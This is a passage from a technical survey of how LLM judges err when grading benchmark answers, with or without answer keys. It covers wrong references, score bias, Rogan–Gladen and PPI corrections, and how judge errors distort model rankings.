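The retrieved passages hardly helped Opus, because eight passages can't show the median of results from hundreds of papers. Even with the passages, Opus accepted 30% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper. A paper reports figures for many devices, so a wrong answer can quote a real figure that belongs to a different device.

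Wrong answers based on database queries were the most convincing. Opus accepted 46.6% of them without help and 26.0% when it could read the queries and their results. It caught some faulty queries, such as one that computed a mean instead of a median. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

The design probably makes the key look a little more useful than it is, because the key came with a tolerance rule, such as 5% for a median, that a judge with only the question and the answer did not have. Qwen3-14B was also grading its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from themselves than from other models, especially without a human-written key. Self-preference can't be the main reason Qwen3-14B accepted wrong answers, though, because Qwen3-8B accepted even more of them.

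### Using the judge's own answer as the key

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) grade without an answer key by having the judge answer the question first, then use its own answer as the reference for grading other responses. They compared this self-reference method with ordinary step-by-step judging for 11 judges. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference gave a higher F1 only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. They expect the threshold to differ on other datasets.

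If the judge's own answer is used as the reference and is wrong, it leads the judge to reject correct responses and accept responses that repeat the mistake. Krumdick and colleagues tested judges separately on questions they had answered correctly and questions they had got wrong. The judge saw one correct and one wrong response and had to pick the correct one. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. All five judges improved on the questions they had answered correctly. On the questions they had got wrong, four did worse and Phi-4 stayed slightly below chance.

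Self-reference therefore ties a judge's verdicts more closely to its own ability to answer. Lin and colleagues measured this as the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging a response to it correctly, after controlling for whether the response was right. Self-reference raised this correlation by about 0.35 on average. They see this as an advantage because a developer can then choose a judge by its benchmark scores. But it also concentrates the judge's errors on hard questions, where a developer most needs reliable verdicts.

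Lin and colleagues also report that when Llama 3.1 405B judged MMLU-Pro responses in the ordinary way, its F1 was 0.89 on questions it answered correctly and 0.33 on the rest. This gap overstates the effect of knowledge. The three models under evaluation were mostly weaker than the judges, so they probably also failed most of the questions that the judges failed. That lowers the base rate of correct responses on those questions, which lowers F1. Leniency widens the gap further, because the share of MMLU-Pro responses that the judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

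### A correct key that the judge disbelieves

When judges had answered a question incorrectly themselves but were given a correct key, kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 (last column of the first table), so they mostly followed the key.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much worse results when they replaced the keys with false ones. They took questions from four collections, including NQ-Open (general knowledge) and SciQ (science), and wrote two one-sentence responses to each question, one matching the original key and the other matching the replacement. For example, they changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. The judge's task was to compare each response with the key it was given, so a judge with the key "126" should accept the response that says 126 and reject the one that says 10.

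They replaced the keys in several ways:

- A random swap used the answer to another question, of the same type (a person for a person, a number for a number).
- A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.
- A popularity swap replaced a person's name with a very famous or very obscure one.
- A knowledge swap used the judge's own answer, on questions where that answer differed from the original key.

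The table shows accuracy in percent with the original key and then with the replacement, for five of the 13 judges.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 → 64.2 | 96.3 → 92.8 | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5 → 69.7 | 95.7 → 89.9 | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7 → 91.5 | 98.7 → 96.6 | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
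| GPT-4o | 96.5 → 59.2 | 96.9 → 83.9 | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 → 95.7 | 99.5 → 98.3 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

GPT-4o's errors were mostly false rejections. With random swaps on NQ-Open, its recall fell from 0.95 to 0.27 because it rejected responses that matched a false key, while its specificity fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. Some reasoning models instead made false acceptances. With random swaps on SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B accepted 93% of the responses that matched the false key, but also 76% of the true responses that contradicted it.

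Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is a fundamental limitation of current judges and that larger models don't solve it. Their results for GPT-5 are evidence against this, since it never lost more than 2.8 points. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also lost far less than the ordinary version.

On SciQ, prompting GPT-4o to reason before its verdict reduced its loss from plausible swaps from 22 points to 18 but increased its loss from random swaps from 49 to 66. In one case, the false key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and rejected the response that matched the key. An explicit instruction to rely only on the key reduced the loss from random swaps on SciQ to 34 points.

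Accuracy barely fell in the knowledge swap, where the replacement key was the judge's own answer. Lee and colleagues infer that judges can follow a key well enough but override it when it contradicts their own knowledge. Two other results support this. Accuracy fell more when the replacement names were famous than when they were obscure, and it fell less on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model's knowledge is probably weaker, than on questions about stable ones.

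The knowledge swap also suggests that judges don't ignore a key just because they disagree with it. On those questions, the original key contradicted the judge's answer, yet the judge was about as accurate with that key as with its own answer as the key. Judges were probably less confident on these questions, and the original key was at least a sensible answer. In *No Free Labels*, judges likewise generally followed correct keys that contradicted their own answers. The large losses from random swaps come from absurd keys, which are rare in real benchmarks. Plausible swaps are more realistic, and GPT-4o still lost 13 points on NQ-Open and 22 on SciQ with them.

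### When the key is wrong

Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, but the key has 15. If the test of the judge takes its labels from the key, every verdict on these two answers goes into the wrong cell of the confusion matrix:

| Response | Verdict | Result according to the key | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Correct | False acceptance | True positive |
| 12 | Incorrect | True negative | False rejection |
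| 15 | Correct | True positive | False acceptance |
| 15 | Incorrect | False rejection | True negative |

Wrong reference answers are common enough to matter. Ballon and colleagues audited 100 disagreements and found 14 dataset errors, most of which were wrong reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4-written MT-Bench references they used and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15. Reference answers computed from data can also be wrong. Six of the 755 solar-cell answers rest on doubtful records, some probably measured under indoor light, although removing those questions changed kappa by at most 0.005.

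Experts make mistakes too, especially on problems that few people can check. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions by the specialists who contributed the problems. They considered using a language model to compare formulas but decided it would add a source of error. Instead, they supplied values for the physical quantities so that each formula became a number.

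OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially seemed to fail several problems. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A judge that accepted those answers before the correction would have been right, but a test based on the original key would have counted them as false acceptances. Because Astra's apparent failures prompted these checks, the key could still contain any mistake that Astra shared with a specialist.

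In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger audit of six physics benchmarks. Physicists examined apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed each to a benchmark error (a wrong reference answer or a flawed question), a grader error (rejection of a correct answer), or a model error (a real mistake).

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
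|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | – | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | – | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases were real mistakes by the model. Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based checkers. On HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions), the grader made only four mistakes when measured against the answer key, but 86 of the questions or keys were faulty.

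A benchmark error doesn't always mean the model's answer was correct, because some questions have no single answer. One CritPt problem didn't specify which of two conventions to use for a quantum system, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

Ansari and colleagues excluded the faulty questions from HLE-Physics, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this increase comes from how the questions were selected. The audit covered only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and removing 86 such questions from 202 would raise a score of 47% to about 82% with no change in the model's answers. The increase is therefore only as reliable as the physicists' decisions about which questions were faulty.

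CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence, because the physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions, excluded only one and used the same grader before and after. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### Obeying the key or flagging it

Judges don't reliably notice when a reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references to contain a mistake while keeping their style. With these references, the judges' kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference, mostly because they rejected correct responses. With references taken from unrelated questions, kappa was 0.50. When judges accepted a response that contradicted an edited reference, they had sometimes recognised the reference as wrong, but more often they had misread the two as agreeing. Lee and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Most judges resisted absurd references far more than plausible ones, which is a concern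 because the mistakes in real references are usually plausible.

Many judge prompts, including those in CompassVerifier, tell the judge to treat the answer key as correct. Others could let the judge overrule the key, or have it follow the key but flag suspected errors. To compare the three policies, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The key is wrong for 50 of the questions. On those 50, the model answers 40 correctly, matches the wrong key on five and gives another wrong answer on the other five. The judge can identify every correct answer and errs only when the policy forces it to.

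| Policy | Precision, by the key | Recall, by the key | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the key | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.950 |
| Overrule the key | 0.950 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Obey and flag, then correct the key | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last row, people correct the 50 keys and the judge grades the responses again. Measured against the original keys, the judge that follows them gets a perfect score despite rejecting 40 correct answers, while the judge that overrules them scores lower despite making no mistakes. The same problem arises when a stronger model serves as the reference judge. If it overrules wrong keys and the judge under test follows them, the comparison counts each resulting disagreement as an error by the judge under test, even though that judge followed its instructions.

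The main argument for obeying the key is that real judges don't know every answer. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the judge's own answers are wrong on 10% of the questions, independently of the keys, then in 1,000 questions the judge will contradict 95 correct keys and fix 45 wrong ones. Overruling the key at every disagreement would then do about twice as much harm as good. If 30% of the keys were wrong, the judge would contradict 70 correct keys and fix 270 wrong ones, so overruling would be the better policy. A developer can't choose between the two policies without some idea of how many keys are wrong. Obeying the key is also safer when it is newer than the judge's training data, because the judge's answer may be out of date.

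Flagging suspected errors in the reference avoids most of this trade-off. Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to grade as if the reference were correct and to record any errors in a separate notes field. A judge could likewise return a verdict based on the reference and a separate warning that the reference may be wrong. The verdicts remain comparable between judges, and people can correct the reference before calculating precision and recall against the truth. Dropping the flagged questions instead could inflate a judge's scores, just as dropping missing verdicts can.

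People have to spend time checking the flagged questions. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the judge is wrong on 10% of the questions, about 145 of 1,000 questions would be flagged, and about 50 of those would have a wrong key. Checking only the questions where the response agrees with the judge and contradicts the key would take less time, but it would miss wrong keys that the response matches.

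## How judge errors change scores and rankings

A model's benchmark score is the share of its responses that the judge accepts. False acceptances raise the score and false rejections lower it. If p is the model's true accuracy, and r and s are again the judge's recall and specificity, then

measured score = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − s)

The first term covers the correct responses and the second the wrong ones. Collecting the terms in p gives

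measured score = (1 − s) + J·p

where J is Youden's J, recall + specificity − 1. A model that gets everything wrong still scores 1 − s, and a model that gets everything right scores only r. For a judge with recall 0.9 and specificity 0.7, J is 0.6:

| True accuracy | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 84% | 90% |

A judge that accepts 90% of correct responses (its recall, r) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity, s) overstates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%. At exactly 75%, the judge wrongly rejects 7.5% of all responses and wrongly accepts another 7.5%, so the errors cancel. In general, the errors cancel when true accuracy is (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − r)].

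Models tend to improve on a benchmark over the years, so the same judge can overstate the accuracy of early models and understate that of later ones. With this judge, a rise in true accuracy from 50% to 90% would appear as one from 60% to 84%.

### Gaps and rankings

If the judge has the same recall and specificity on two models' answers, the term 1 − s cancels when we subtract their scores, and the measured gap is J times the true gap. When J is 0.6, a 10-point lead looks like a 6-point lead, but the better model still ranks first unless sampling error reverses the order.

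The ranking can change if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A is right 84% of the time and model B 88%. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 on both, but its recall is 0.98 on A and 0.92 on B, perhaps because B writes its answers in less familiar forms. A then scores 83.1% and B 81.6%, so a 6-point difference in recall reverses B's 4-point lead. A similar difference may explain the change of leader on Omni-MATH-2, where Omni-Judge ranked Kimi K2 Thinking above Gemini 3 Pro.

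*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a ranking can even reverse completely when questions have two possible answers. The judge has no answer key and compares each response with its own answer. Suppose it is right on 80% of the questions, and two better models get all of those right plus some of the rest, for totals of 85% and 90%. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge, so the judge agrees with the 85% model on 95% of questions and with the 90% model on 90%.

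A judge without an answer key can misrank models that are better than itself, even though real models don't overlap so neatly. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, to supply the labels for ranking ten leading models on that benchmark. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank models incorrectly. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share g of each model's responses, its score for a model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − g. It is then certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − g), which is 6 points for a judge with 97% agreement. This threshold covers the worst case, in which all the errors on the better model are false rejections and all the errors on the other are false acceptances. But leading models often differ by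 only a point or two, so a much less uneven split of errors can change their order.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If recall and specificity are known, solving the score equation for p removes the bias:

corrected score = (measured score + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends using it for language model judges and estimating r and s from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled.

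Suppose the judge accepts 780 of 1,000 test responses. In the calibration set, it accepts 90 of 100 correct responses and rejects 70 of 100 wrong ones. The corrected score is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.60, or 80%.

The uncertainty comes from the test set and from both halves of the calibration set. With n test responses, n₁ correct calibration responses and n₀ wrong ones, and with m for the measured score, the standard error is approximately

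√[ m(1 − m)/n + p²·r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − p)²·s(1 − s)/n₀ ] / J

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 80% ± 9.4 points in this example. Lee and colleagues use a version that works better with small samples. It adds one success and one failure to each half of the calibration set and makes similar small adjustments to the test count and the centre of the interval, giving a range of 71% to 91% here.

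An interval based on the raw score alone would run from about 75% to 81%, which looks much more precise because it ignores uncertainty about the judge. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with these error rates, such intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the break-even point. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from recall, because most responses are correct. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels between correct and wrong responses to shorten the interval. Under their rule, a developer would label about twice as many correct responses as wrong ones here. But the developer doesn't know whether a response is correct until someone has labelled it. If 80% of responses are correct, finding 100 wrong ones at random takes about 500 labels.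 A random sample of 200 would contain about 160 correct and 40 wrong responses, and would give nearly the same interval as their rule.

The number of labels needed depends on the score. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels bring the interval below 10 points in width. The raw score in that example is 30%, which this judge would give to a model that gets everything wrong, so much of the interval would fall below zero and is cut off. At a true accuracy of 80%, their formula requires about 580 labels for that width, split evenly, even with an unlimited number of test responses.

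### How many human labels a judge can save

Someone with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of those responses that people marked correct. At a true accuracy of 80%, this estimate has a margin of error of 5.5 points. The margin in the worked example is larger because the correction uses labels to estimate two error rates, then divides the resulting noise by J.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone. If recall and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 when the evaluated model's accuracy is 50%, above 0.89 when it is 80%, and above 0.93 when it is 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough. On that benchmark, judges predict which of two responses people prefer, which is harder than judging whether an answer matches a key.

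Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the same labels more efficiently. It starts from the human-labelled sample's own accuracy and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's scores on the test set and on that sample:

estimate = human score on sample + λ × (judge's score on test set − judge's score on sample)

If the judge's average score is lower on the human-labelled sample than on the full test set, the sample was probably a little harder than average, so the method raises the estimate. PPI++, a refinement of this method, chooses the weight λ on the judge's scores to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge's scores are uninformative, λ is near zero and the human score stays almost unchanged.

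The table compares the margins of error for a true accuracy of 80%, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Judge with recall 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Judge with recall and specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.8 points | ±2.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points | ±2.3 points |

PPI++ is more precise than Rogan–Gladen with either judge, but its human-labelled calibration set must be representative of the test set. Rogan–Gladen only requires the judge's recall and specificity to be the same in both sets. Suppose a developer tests the model with 80% accuracy but uses a calibration set in which only half of its answers are correct. The judge with recall 0.90 and specificity 0.70 accepts 60% of the calibration set and 78% of the test set. With λ = 1, the original form of PPI, the estimate is the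 calibration set's 50% accuracy plus the 18-point difference in acceptance rates. This gives 68%, which is 12 points too low, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 80%.

Dorner and colleagues found a limit on how much any unbiased method can gain from a judge when people label a random sample. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge can at best multiply the number of human labels by

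1 / (1 − ρ²)

Their main theorem is that this factor is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. A developer with 200 human labels could therefore get an estimate at most as precise as one from 400 human labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies. In their experiments on MMLU, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little, but the factor stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the evaluated model.

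These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem doesn't depend on how recent the models are. It does depend on judging being about as hard as answering, and an answer key makes judging much easier. With the error rates that Han and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5 in their solar-cell study, the factor is about 1.5 when the judge has only the question and the response, and about 30 when it also has the key. The "factor of two" is therefore a serious limit for judges without a key but mostly irrelevant for good judges with one.

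### Pass-or-fail decisions

Some developers only need to know whether a model's error rate is below a threshold. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that threshold into a limit on the share of answers the judge rejects, then make the limit stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the limit is a 10% error rate. A judge with recall 0.9 and specificity 0.7 would reject 16% of the responses from a model exactly at the limit: 7% that are wrong and 9% that are correct. With 10,000 verdicts and known judge error rates, a model would pass at a 5% risk of error if the judge rejected less than about 15.4% of its responses, equivalent to a true error rate of 9%. If the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from 100 human labels, 10 of them for wrong responses, the rejection cut-off drops to 10.7%. The judge would reject 10% of even a perfect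 model's responses, so a model would need a true error rate of about 1% to have an even chance of passing. If the developer used only the 100 human labels, a model with a true error rate of about 5% would have the same chance.

Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the performance a test loses because the judge's error rates have to be estimated. In their simulations, this gap affected every practical method, including versions of PPI. The PPI versions were better than the team's own test at passing models that deserved to pass, but the team prefers its test because it also shows how good the judge is.

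### One calibration set for several models

Since Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's recall and specificity, a developer could measure them once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, objects that this is safe only if the judge is equally accurate on every model's responses. If its actual recall and specificity on a new model are r′ and s′, the corrected score is wrong by

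[ p(r′ − r) − (1 − p)(s′ − s) ] / J

Dividing by J amplifies the effect of the mismatch. A mismatch that moves the raw score by 3 points moves the corrected score by 3.3 points when J is 0.9 and by 10 points when J is 0.3.

Fiedler tested this on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B to judge answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 3's true score was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table gives estimates of its lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

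| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error two to three times as large. Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead.

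These judges were unusually poor. On Gemma 3's biology answers, J was 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4, barely better than chance. On Qwen's, it was 0.38 and 0.53. A judge with a reliable answer key would normally do far better. But shared calibration was also misleading in mathematics, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67. Gemma 3 and Qwen were almost tied, with a true difference of 0.3 points, yet shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

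Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models. In mathematics, however, the intervals for that difference included zero, so the check did not detect a problem. The check can fail, for example, when a judge is more lenient towards one model. If recall is 5 points higher and specificity 5 points lower for that model, J is the same for both models, but with J at 0.6 the favoured model's corrected score is about 8 points too high. Comparing recall and specificity separately would show the difference in leniency.

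Checking each model requires human labels for each one, which undoes much of the reduction in labeling that made shared calibration attractive. If the check supports using shared rates, the developer can reuse them for later evaluations of the same models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach to uneven judges: it builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of responses.

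### Calibrating against a stronger judge

A developer without human labels might estimate recall and specificity from a stronger judge's verdicts and put them into the correction. In the main example of the section on reference judges, where the model's true accuracy is 0.90, the judge accepts 82% of the responses. With its apparent recall of 0.897 and apparent specificity of 0.726, the corrected score is

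(0.82 + 0.726 − 1) / (0.897 + 0.726 − 1) = 0.876

This is exactly the share of responses that the reference judge accepts. Apparent recall and specificity describe how the judge's verdicts relate to the reference judge's, so using them to correct the judge's score can only recover the reference judge's own score. This is also true when the two judges make the same mistakes. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of 0.876.

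A second correction, using the reference judge's true recall and specificity (both 0.97), raises the score from 0.876 to 0.90: (0.876 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.90. Measuring those rates requires trusted labels, normally from people. Without them, the score after the first correction is only an estimate of what the stronger judge would have reported, which can still be useful if that judge is too expensive to run on every response.

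### Similar F1, opposite errors

The bias in a raw score is the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, divided by the number of responses. F1 depends mainly on the sum of these two error counts. Two judges can therefore have almost the same F1 but give a model very different scores.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that check an AI agent's work against a list of criteria, such as whether a spreadsheet calculates a ratio correctly. Investment bankers labelled 2,464 criteria across 24 tasks and found that the agents had met 66.3% of them. The table compares the researchers' own checking system, Gandalf, running on two models. "Unmet" is the positive class for F1. The last two rows are calculated from the published error counts, which are averages over three runs.

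| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| Unmet criteria wrongly passed | 115 | 22 |
| Met criteria wrongly failed | 111 | 266 |
| Share of criteria passed | 66.4% | 56.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.897 | 0.905 |

The difference in F1 between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol is within the margin of error, but Gemini 3 Flash reproduces the human pass rate almost exactly, while GPT-6.1-Sol understates it by 10 points. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this problem either, and is even slightly higher for GPT-6.1-Sol. Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy is reasonable if the scores will be corrected, because higher balanced accuracy means a higher Youden's J, which makes the correction more stable. It is misleading if the scores will be published uncorrected.

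Which error is worse depends on how the judge is used. Dücker and colleagues point out that wrongly passing a criterion during training can reward bad work, while wrongly failing one only withholds credit from good work. GPT-6.1-Sol might therefore be the better choice for training, although they did not test this.

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the balance of errors to choose the judge for *Legal Research Bench*, a legal research benchmark. They wrote 413 questions, each with about nine criteria. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations check out. Three attorneys and three candidate judges graded 341 criteria from 45 responses. The error columns give shares of all 341 criteria, and F1 is calculated from them with "met" as the positive class.

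| Judge | Agreement with attorneys | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Share passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 66.3% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 60.7% | 0.90 |
| Attorney majority | – | – | – | 67.7% | – |

Gemini had a slightly higher kappa, but Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys' and its errors were more evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails. They worried that one-sided errors would compound, since a response that fails one criterion fails overall. If errors were independent, GPT-5.4 would pass only about 37% of responses that truly met nine criteria, and Gemini about 25%. In practice, GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys on 86.7% of whole responses, with a kappa of 0.71. Its errors must therefore cluster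 in relatively few responses, so they compound less than independent errors would.

Choosing a judge whose false passes and false fails cancel out makes sense for raw scores, but the errors cancel only near the base rate at which they were measured. With Gemini 3 Flash, the investment-banking checker's errors cancel when an agent meets about 67% of the criteria, which is very close to the share that the tested agents met. If its error rates stayed the same, it would give an agent that met 90% of the criteria a score of about 85%, and one that met 40% a score of about 46%. A developer comparing a wide range of models therefore needs to look at recall and specificity as well as the overall pass rate.

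### Testing the judge inside the comparison

Researchers often skip these checks. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published from 2020 to March 2026 in the main archive for language-processing research. Of the 61 that used automated judges, only 14 (23%) compared them with people. The share may differ in other fields, but papers on uncertainty depend heavily on correctness verdicts.

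The papers study methods for estimating how confident a model is in an answer. A good method gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and the usual measure of this is AUROC. Computing AUROC requires a judge to label each answer as correct or wrong, so judge errors can make a good method look bad.

Ilia and Aziz tested how judge errors change the ranking of seven confidence methods, using four small language models and questions from two trivia collections. They ranked the methods with human verdicts, then again with each of several automated judges, from simple text matching to GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows where each group of judges ranked the method that was truly best. Each value in a range is the average over the judges in that group for one combination of model and question set.

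| Judge's F1 | Average position of the best method, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 6.0 |
| Below 0.3 | 1.2 to 6.4 |

Judges with a high F1 clearly distorted scores and rankings less, but F1 was only a rough predictor of the distortion. Some judges with F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 ranked the methods much more accurately than others in the same range. The best methods usually lost the most AUROC. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, the best method had an AUROC of 0.92 with human verdicts. Judges with F1 above 0.7 lowered it by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.07 for the worst method.

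How methods rank depends partly on which answers the judge gets wrong. If it rejects correct answers to which one method gave high confidence, that method loses credit it deserved, while a method that was unsure about the same answers gains. Similarly, rankings of models reverse when the judge's error rates differ between models, and a single F1 score averages over those differences.

Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend validating a judge on the comparison it will be used for, by checking whether it ranks the models in the same order as people. Their own study used about 100 human-labelled answers for each combination of model and question set, which was enough to separate good judges from bad ones. For a leaderboard, this would mean having people grade a random sample of responses from every model. Distinguishing two models that differ by a point or two would take far more labels, unless the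 judge is accurate enough for its grades to supplement the human ones.
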